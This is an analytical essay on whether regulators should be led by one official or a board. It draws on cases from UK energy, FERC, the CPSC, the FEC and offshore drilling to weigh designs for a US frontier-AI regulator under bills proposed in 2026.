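An episode in 1995 helps explain why. Stephen Littlechild, the electricity regulator, had told the regional distribution companies in August 1994 to cut their prices by 11 to 17 per cent. Critics thought the cuts were too small. One company then offered its shareholders so much money to reject a takeover bid that the critics seemed to be right. In March 1995, just after the government had sold shares in two power generators, Littlechild announced that he would reconsider, and electricity shares fell sharply. That summer he ordered further cuts of 10 to 13 per cent.

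Investors disliked the surprise, but customers paid less because one official could admit his mistake and correct it within a year. A board might have avoided the first decision, since another member could have questioned the companies' figures. If it had made the same decision, though, it might have taken longer to reverse it. The episode illustrates what each side in the debate values, but it is a poor example of capture.

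It is difficult to judge whether boards made capture less likely. Households gained the right to choose their gas and electricity supplier just before a board replaced the single energy regulator, and the 2000 act also gave the regulator a new main duty to protect consumers. If prices or enforcement improved after that, the board might not have been the reason.

Later problems show that boards did not guarantee good regulation. In 2016 Britain's competition authority estimated that households had been paying about £1.4 billion a year more for energy than they would in a fully competitive market. It blamed this partly on Ofgem's rule limiting how many tariffs a supplier could offer. In water, Thames Water's debt roughly tripled between 2006 and 2017, while a board regulated it. The government announced in 2025 that it would abolish the water regulator. Mistaken policy could explain these failures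 as easily as industry influence could, and water companies had begun borrowing heavily under the last director general.

### Ties at the energy regulator

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a five-seat board, regulates wholesale electricity sales in the United States. When a utility files new terms, the Federal Power Act generally lets them take effect after 60 days unless the board acts, so a tied vote lets the proposal through. In the autumn of 2021, FERC had two members from each party, and two important proposals took effect after tied votes within two weeks of each other.

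The first came from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states. PJM holds auctions to choose which power plants it will pay to be available in future years. In 2019 FERC had made PJM apply a minimum price to bids from plants with state subsidies, including wind, solar and nuclear plants. This made it harder for subsidized plants to win and helped plants that burned fossil fuels. In 2021 PJM asked to apply the minimum price much more narrowly. FERC announced on September 29 that the change had taken effect because its members were "divided two against two".

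According to Utility Dive, Chairman Richard Glick and Allison Clements supported the change, while James Danly and Mark Christie opposed it. Two associations of power producers challenged the change in court and lost. The tie thus helped some power companies and hurt others.

The second proposal came from Southern Company and other utilities in the southeast, which wanted an electronic market for trading spare power. They predicted that it would save $40 million to more than $100 million a year by 2037. This time Glick and Clements were opposed. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Commissioners Each Explain Southeast Energy Market Exchange Impasse* (2021), they thought the plan created too many risks for competition and open access to power lines. The vote tied, and the market took effect on October 12. Each tie favoured whoever had filed the proposal, so within two weeks the same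 two members had gained from one tie and lost from another.

Glick's control of the staff slowed the second proposal but could not stop it. The utilities had applied in February and asked for approval by May. In a statement published by FERC, Danly complained that staff working under the chairman had twice sent letters asking for more information, and that each reply restarted the 60-day clock. He called the second letter frivolous, saying the answers were already in the file. He accepted that the first might have been legitimate and that he had occasionally used such letters himself. The two letters delayed the market by five months.

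The tie may also have given the utilities more than they would have settled for. Their agreement included a clause that would make it very hard for FERC to change the terms later. Glick objected to the clause, and the utilities offered, with conditions, to limit it to part of the agreement. Danly argued that because FERC had issued no order, the original version was now in force and the clause covered the whole agreement. FERC later accepted amendments.

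Congress had changed the law in 2018 so that people could challenge such ties in court. Each member must now explain their position in writing, and judges treat the board's inaction as an order. In July 2023 a federal appeals court returned the tie over the southeastern market to FERC and struck down a related order that a majority had passed, as Justia's *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. FERC* (2023) recounts. That December another appeals court used the four members' statements in PJM's case to decide that the evidence supported PJM's change. A tie at FERC therefore still favours a company that wants new terms, but its opponents can at least ask a judge to examine the members' public reasoning.

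### A safety board with changing majorities

Vacancies have changed control of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) repeatedly, sometimes for only a few weeks.

| Period | Members in office | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 to late 2012 | Two Democrats, two Republicans | Some agreements, with the hardest questions postponed |
| Early 2020 | Two Democrats, two Republicans | A Democratic acting chair had no majority |
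| September–October 2021 | Two Republicans, one Democrat | Republicans changed the annual plan |
| November 2021 | Two Democrats, two Republicans | The even split returned |
| May–August 2025 | Two Republicans | The two delegated nearly all powers to the chair |
| August 2025–August 2026 | One Republican | The acting chair ran the agency alone |
| From September 8, 2026 | Three members | The board had a quorum again |

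Nancy Nord's article for the Cato Institute describes a proposal that failed in 2011–12 because the agency's four members split evenly. When one Republican seat fell vacant, the two Democrats revived the proposal without addressing the objections that had blocked it. Nord also recalls a member who voted with the other party on a disputed matter, then withdrew the vote after a concerted campaign from outside the agency. She does not say who organised the campaign, but an interest group can change the outcome on an evenly divided board by persuading a single member.

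Members do not always vote with their party. National Law Review's *2020 CPSC Outlook* noted that recent members had been less likely than earlier ones to follow party lines, which may have made the even split in 2020 easier to manage.

In September 2021 an empty seat gave the Republicans a temporary majority, which they used to change the agency's plan for the coming year, although the president and the acting chair were both Democrats. The acting chair disputed the vote, and on October 1 the Republicans resolved, again by two votes to one, that the agency's general counsel had no power to nullify it (Product Safety Letter, 2021). The empty seat made policy less steady in this case, whereas supporters of boards expect staggered terms to make it steadier.

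The clearest accusation of favouring a company dates from 2018. The board, which then had a Democratic majority, sued to force a recall of jogging strollers whose front wheels could come off. The company blamed users for not fastening the wheels properly. Republicans gained a majority later that year and settled the case by three votes to two. The settlement required the company to offer users replacement parts but not to recall the strollers. The *Washington Post* reported in 2019 that the Republican acting chair had kept the Democratic members from learning about the investigation in its early stages, another example of a chair withholding information from colleagues.

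In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the CPSC. The law lets two members act as a quorum for up to six months, but one of the two remaining Republicans was about to leave. On his last day, August 22, the two voted to give the chair almost all of the board's authority, except for certain subpoenas, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC* (2025). A board can therefore turn itself into something close to a single-head agency without a change in the law. Morrison Foerster's *It Takes Three to Quorum* reports that the agency largely continued many of its main tasks. By September 2026 two new members had joined the acting chair, so the original reason for the arrangement no longer applied.

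### The election regulator

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on money in federal campaigns. No more than three of its six members may belong to the same party, and most important decisions need four votes. The candidates and parties it regulates choose its members through the president and the Senate, so capture of the FEC would mean politicians protecting themselves.

The FEC's deadlock rate depends on which decisions are counted. The Congressional Research Service found in 2009 that ties had affected about 13 per cent of enforcement matters and 17 per cent of requests for legal advice, with members always splitting along party lines. It found no ties on new rules. A former Democratic member's office estimated that 30 per cent of enforcement matters deadlocked in 2016.

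These figures are difficult to compare, so they cannot show by themselves that the board became more divided. The 2009 study counted votes that essentially stopped the board from acting on the substance of a matter. *Supplemental Responses*, by Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, answered a later congressional question that covered every enforcement matter with at least one vote that fell short of four. If the members split on whether a campaign broke the law deliberately but agree to fine it anyway, the broader count includes the case as a deadlock, while the narrower one may not.

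The ties that do end a case usually protect the person under investigation. In 2023 Joseph Morelle, a Democratic congressman, said that the FEC's staff had found reason to believe the law had been broken in 26 of 56 matters involving Donald Trump, and that Republican members had voted down all 26. Such a finding is only enough to open an investigation. Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023) reports that Republicans feared a different structure would bring more politics into decisions. That fear is reasonable because a board with an odd number of seats could let one party investigate the other's candidates before an election. But a rule that prevents this also lets each party protect its own side.

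Courts are a weaker check on the FEC than on FERC. A person who complains to the FEC can sue if it dismisses the complaint. But in 2018 and 2021, a federal appeals court held that judges could not review a dismissal when the members who blocked the case had cited their discretion over which cases to pursue. By citing this discretion, three members could stop an investigation and keep a court from examining their reasons.

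The FEC has also lost its quorum of four members four times, counting the loss in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The previous loss ended in December 2020, when the Senate confirmed three members on the same day. In 2025 the FEC lost its quorum on April 30, when a Republican member resigned. State and Federal Communications (2026) reports that another Republican left in October, leaving two Democrats as the only members. Although they faced no opposition on the board, they could not act without a quorum.

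President Trump nominated two Republicans to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in February 2026. By the end of April the Senate had not confirmed them, and the FEC could not open investigations, impose fines, write rules or hold public meetings, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). When a political group sued the FEC for taking too long over a complaint, the agency notified the court that it lacked a quorum.

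The rules remained in force, as Garrett (2025) explains, and the Justice Department could still prosecute crimes. A restored board can also take up old cases, but the government generally has only five years to seek a civil penalty, so some violators escape punishment if the seats stay empty long enough. At the product-safety agency, the last member could use powers that the board had delegated to the chair. Campaign-finance law prevented this at the FEC by requiring four votes. That requirement kept one party's remaining members from taking over the agency, but it also left the agency unable to enforce the law.

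### The Minerals Management Service

A single director ran the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator. It leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and enforced safety rules on their platforms. The director worked under the secretary of the interior, who could dismiss her.

Some staff at the Minerals Management Service were much too close to the industry. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that nearly a third of the employees in a Denver office that sold the government's share of oil and gas had accepted gifts from companies. In May 2010 the inspector general reported that an inspector in Louisiana had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company, and had found no violations. In both offices, companies dealt with officials several levels below the top.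 These officials did not need the director's approval to do any of this, and they would not have needed a board's.

The agency's long delay over one safety rule is more relevant to its leadership. From the early 1990s it considered requiring companies to adopt a full safety management system, including training, maintenance and hazard analysis. The industry preferred a voluntary programme. The agency formally proposed a limited requirement in 2009, and BP wrote to oppose such detailed rules. On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. The agency's successor issued a broader rule that October.

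A series of directors under presidents of both parties left the rule unfinished for almost two decades, although a single head was supposed to be faster and easier to blame. Elizabeth Birnbaum, the director at the time of the spill, resigned within six weeks, but she had held the job for less than a year. The public knew who was in charge but had no way to penalise the earlier directors who had put off the rule. A board member could at least have objected to the delay in public.

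The delay fits capture by inaction, but Carrigan found that voters and legislators were pressing the agency in the same direction as the industry. The agency also had only about 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. Carrigan and Poole note that conflicting tasks can change how a regulator behaves.

After the spill, the interior secretary divided the agency's work among three new offices, each still headed by a single director. One now sells leases, another enforces safety rules and the third collects the money.

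Congress had used a similar remedy in 1974 on the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member board that both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics accused the commission of neglecting safety for the sake of promotion. Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also a board. In both industries, reformers thought that combining promotion with safety had weakened the regulator, and they separated the two without changing how many people were in charge.

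## Who should head a frontier-AI regulator

As of early December 2026, Congress had not created a regulator for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The closest thing to one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models with their developers' cooperation. In September, President Trump and six technology executives signed an AI safety accord, but *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly about audits. A White House group called the Super Intelligence Force has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

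In June 2026, new export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its two most advanced models, and OpenAI significantly changed one of its own models at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal reports that both companies thought the government had overreacted, and that Silicon Valley leaders complained about its improvised approach. Several of those leaders have since backed some kind of regulator.

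### Proposals for a single head

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published model bills in 2024 and 2025 that put one official in charge. Under the first, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, an administrator would have issued permits for the riskiest systems.

An AI board might deadlock, which would be harmful in a field where a decision may have to come within weeks. Its members might also all come to share one viewpoint, but that worry applies at least as much to a single head, who brings only one to begin with. The advantage of a single head is that a new president can change that viewpoint in a day by replacing one person.

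In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would have written CAISI into law under a single director appointed by the secretary of commerce. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

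In July they introduced a narrower bill that gave most of the director's duties to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates this job in one line among its definitions, which lets the secretary make the appointment and sets no term, qualifications or budget. The department's other under secretaries need the president's nomination and a Senate vote. A developer that wanted a friendly regulator would have to persuade only the secretary, and opponents would have no confirmation hearing at which to object.

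The under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum standards for developers' safety plans and rules for licensing the outside organisations that check them. Panels of experts could advise on those licences but would have no vote. The secretary would keep the power to suspend a dangerous model in an emergency.

The July bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The under secretary could raise that threshold, which would release some developers from the rules, but could not lower it. She would have to publish her reasons and base them on risk, but a captured under secretary could still narrow the regulator's reach on her own. Even an honest one could not extend it to a dangerous model trained with less computing.

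The bill sets stricter independence rules for the outside checkers than for the under secretary who licenses them. A checking organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and report its funding sources, and it loses its licence if a change compromises that independence. The provision creating the under secretary has no similar requirements, so the ordinary federal ethics laws would apply to whoever holds the office.

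Three bills were competing by early December. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on December 2, Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act the next day, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary could block a release, and government evaluators would work inside the companies. The other two would rely on outside organisations for testing.

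Other bills would give powers to different single-head agencies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Another bill would have the National Security Agency review models before release. If Congress passed several such bills, a developer might have to win over more than one official, though each would control a different decision.

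### Proposals for a board

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on July 14, 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it.

Under Hassabis's plan, a board of independent technical experts would review AI models, and the industry would again pay for it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. They would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process was shown to work, no developer could release a model in the United States without going through it.

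Within days, the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new body would report to the SEC, but it was still unclear how the body would be funded or how closely the SEC would supervise it. The SEC is itself a board, so an industry might need a majority on both. This would add less protection than the SEC's five seats suggest, because the SEC had no opposition members when Piper counted.

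Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an agency like the federal nuclear or energy commissions. Both are traditional boards of the kind Kavanaugh defended, and a new AI commission could have the same problems with vacancies, ties and strong chairs.

California nearly created a board for AI. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed a majority of five, and legislative leaders the other four. The governor's seats included one each for the AI industry, open-source developers and an expert in AI safety. Each interest would have been represented without coming near a majority, although colleagues might have deferred to the industry's member on technical questions, as Smith warned.

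The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House Republican bill, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could open an investigation only by majority vote. That is a high threshold for a body that cannot punish anyone, because an unjustified investigation would do a company little harm. The board would be much harder to stall if any two members could open an investigation.

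### One agency or one person

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, meaning one agency, which either a board or one official could run. British practice since 2000 suggests a board. In either case, developers would have one agency to lobby.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed something close to a sole agency for the United States. Her National AI Charter Authority would supervise AI companies, manage the testing of their systems and be funded by their fees. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that a company worth $1 billion or more would need its charter from Congress itself, with reapproval every ten years. An industry would have trouble capturing 535 legislators, but legislators accept campaign donations, and a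 deadlock in Congress could close a company that had done nothing wrong.

### Whether developers want the same things

In their telecoms study, Bergman and Fredén favoured single heads where the regulated firms had similar interests, so the choice for an AI regulator may depend on how closely the interests of the few large developers align.

AI developers agree on some important points. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, usually bitter rivals, both praised Hassabis's plan. Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to the government's interventions in June. Every developer gains from quick reviews and clear limits on the power to block a model.

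AI companies disagree about how fast development should go. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes his outline as more detailed and restrictive than proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

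Companies that publish their models for anyone to download have another set of interests. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the best of these open models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. If a 90-day wait applied only to the leading companies and the open developers kept up the same pace, the leaders could lose nearly three-quarters of that lead. A rule that also bound the open developers, many of them Chinese, could instead protect the leaders from cheaper competition.

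Such conflicts give a regulator useful informants for only some of its decisions. A telecoms company that rents a rival's lines knows what it pays and can complain if the price is too high. An AI developer can likewise complain that a rule favours its rival, but it usually cannot warn the regulator that the tests of the rival's unreleased model were too easy, because it cannot see the results. It may also not want to give that warning if it hopes to take the same tests soon.

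AI developers therefore resemble fixed broadband firms when they argue over who may compete, and mobile firms when they all want lighter testing. Bergman and Fredén's results slightly favour a single head in the second case, but this is a weak reason to choose one because their study measured capture so indirectly.

### Thirty days to decide

A short deadline changes what deadlock costs, and the proposals differ on who pays for it.

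| Proposal | If the government does not act |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer cannot release the model |
| American AI Security Act | The developer may release it after the deadline |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The system stays in use |

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would put the National Security Agency in charge of AI reviews. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days for each review, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

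That default protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it also means a developer gains as much from delay as from approval. Under the agency's single director, a shortage of testers could cause a delay, as could an official who let the file wait. A board could also be delayed by a tied vote, a missing quorum or a chair who did not call a vote.

The MONITOR Act would reverse this by requiring approval before release. A developer would then need a working regulator, and empty seats would hurt it. The developer would also have to capture enough members to win approval, so a board would resist capture well. The drawback is that harmless models would have to wait for approval too.

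A board can meet a 30-day deadline if its members are prepared. Federal open-meetings law normally requires a week's public notice of a meeting, but members can also vote in writing without meeting. Testing is likely to take most of the 30 days. If the staff need 25, members will have five to read a technical file, and those without their own advisers will depend heavily on the staff's summary.

The rules on incomplete applications also matter. Requests for more information delayed the southeastern electricity market by five months, and an AI regulator with the same power could stretch a 30-day deadline to several months. If the regulator lacked that power, a developer could withhold an unfavorable test result and wait for the deadline to pass.

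Congress could also combine the two forms by letting either a single director or a majority of a five-member board stop a release. Suppose again that a developer has a 20 per cent chance of capturing any given official. To keep regulators from stopping a dangerous model, it would have to capture the director and at least three board members, and the chance of that is 20% × 5.8%, or about 1.2 per cent.

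The same arrangement makes unjustified stops more likely. If each official instead has a 20 per cent chance of being far too cautious, the director or a board majority would block a safe model 24.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the director alone. Congress could limit the damage by making the director's order expire after 30 days unless the board confirmed it.

### Where the experts work

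The Council on Foreign Relations article, two of whose authors were senior AI officials at federal agencies, argues that people who can test frontier models properly are the scarcest resource. Most of them now work at private companies. Developers also decide what outsiders may see, usually one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement.

The regulator's budget would be small next to the largest developers' spending. The Great American AI Act draft offered CAISI $300 million over three years. The FRONTIER Act classes developers as "very large" if they spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so CAISI would have had at most 3 per cent of what any of them spends.

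Having one expert on a five-member board may not protect it from capture. If she is the only member who can judge a safety test, the other four may follow her, and the developers will know whom to persuade. Giving each member a technical adviser would help more than adding two more generalists. A single head with a strong technical staff could do as well, provided she listens to staff who disagree with each other.

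Paying outside organisations to do the testing creates another weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations authors compare this to credit ratings before 2008, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Politico reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator hoping for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. The Council on Foreign Relations authors would fund safety standards from outside the industry and let developers pay only for shared testing equipment.

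The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would avoid that problem and see more of what happens inside a company. But they would work among its staff, which is how the cultural capture that Kwak describes begins. They might also hope for jobs there, at salaries the government could not match.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence for "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024). Fifteen mentioned companies shaping the policy agenda, and nine mentioned companies managing information. The interviews show what these experts believe, and do not measure how much the influence changed policy. Adding board members does little against either kind of influence, because both can affect all the members at once.

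### Two possible captors

Developers are the obvious candidates to capture an AI regulator. Anthropic's draft bill shows how a company can support regulation and still try to limit it. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the company put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. An Anthropic spokesperson described the proposals as sensible policies that the company had advocated since June.

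The numbers in Anthropic's draft are weak evidence against it, because the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers and Politico traced the language to California's AI laws. The word "imminent" is more important, because a regulator may be able to show that a model is dangerous long before it can show that the danger is close, and an official who did not want to act could always say the danger was not close enough.

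Critics also fear capture by one school of thought, whose members think the main danger is that advanced AI will escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. In October 2023 Politico reported that a network backed by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, had paid for AI fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. The network's critics said this drew attention from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination.

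This doesn't fit the usual definition of capture well. People who sincerely want to prevent disasters are not seeking cheaper imports or a protected market, and their view of the public interest may turn out to be right. The better reason for concern is that a regulator focused on one kind of danger can neglect others. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not lost jobs or privacy. The Council on Foreign Relations paper predicts that people will distrust a regulator whose tests ignore these everyday concerns.

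The two groups may also want the same rule for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called this "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after the American laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they removed legal competition for a day. Strict limits on open models could bring together people who fear catastrophe and companies that fear cheaper rivals. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere, but that the leading companies are also commercially vulnerable.

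A single head could come entirely from either group. A board can include both, along with people who belong to neither, but it may deadlock. In Ljungqvist and Raff's model, strong enough evidence breaks such a deadlock, but AI testing is not yet good enough to do this reliably. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, there is no settled science of frontier assessment, and results are often reported without their uncertainty. Two members could therefore read the same test results and both reasonably keep their original opinions.

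A consensus rule would make this worse, because whichever side preferred the default could refuse to agree. Under majority rule the members in the middle decide, so the outcome depends heavily on who they are and whether they stay independent.

FINRA has more public governors than industry governors on its board to try to protect the median vote from capture. The Council on Foreign Relations paper reports a continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the public governors' conflicts of interest change over time and the board moves away from public priorities. A governor who was independent when she joined might later take a seat on a company's board, or start hoping for one.

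A narrow public majority is very vulnerable to public governors drifting to the industry's side. For example, a board might have 13 governors, with the industry's governors always voting together and each public governor having a 20 per cent chance of drifting.

| Public governors | Industry governors | Chance of an industry majority |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 79% |
| 9 | 4 | 26% |
| 10 | 3 | 12% |
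| 13 | 0 | 0.7% |

On a board with seven public governors and six from the industry, the industry gains a majority if one public governor sides with it. If each public governor has the same 20 per cent chance of doing so as a single head, the board is about four times as likely to be captured. The public needs ten of the 13 seats before the board is less likely to be captured than a single head. In practice, industry governors sometimes disagree, which would lower all but the last figure in the table. Hassabis wants independent experts to review the models, which could put his board nearer the bottom of the table, but an expert who owns shares in a developer or plans to return to one is only partly independent.

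### Who could dismiss the regulator

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the members of a new federal AI board as easily as dismissing an under secretary. Khanna's model would therefore offer much less protection from the White House than it did when Congress designed the nuclear and energy regulators.

A FINRA-style body might be an exception, because its governors would be private citizens whom the president did not appoint. But the president can dismiss the SEC members who would supervise them. The courts might also treat the governors as government officials if Congress gave them enough power. The Supreme Court did so in 2010 with the members of a nominally private board that oversees auditors under the SEC's supervision. If the new body were freer of the president, its independence would depend more on the companies that funded it.

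The Commerce Department's handling of computer chips suggests what pressure an official there could face. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large customer of the chip maker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure, and House Democrats have opened an inquiry. Nothing published so far proves capture, but all three leading bills would put the AI regulator in this department.

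State laws, which no president can revoke, would still bind developers if a federal regulator stopped enforcing its rules. California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new obligations in several areas, but none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

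### Congress in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and will take control in January, but they will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry.

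The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three December bills with sponsors from both parties. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, but Obernolte had not sponsored the new FRONTIER Act. Representative Ted Lieu wanted to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the old Congress ended. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had gone further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

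Congress had also not settled which of its committees would handle AI. The incoming House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, had not ruled out a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Congress's choice will affect capture too, because an industry can apply pressure through the committee that controls a regulator's budget.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the secretary of commerce's emergency powers would start almost immediately. If Congress passed it in July 2027, the main rules would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. A new secretary could take over the regulator within weeks of it gaining its full powers. Staggered board terms would once have slowed such a change, but a new president could now dismiss board members too.
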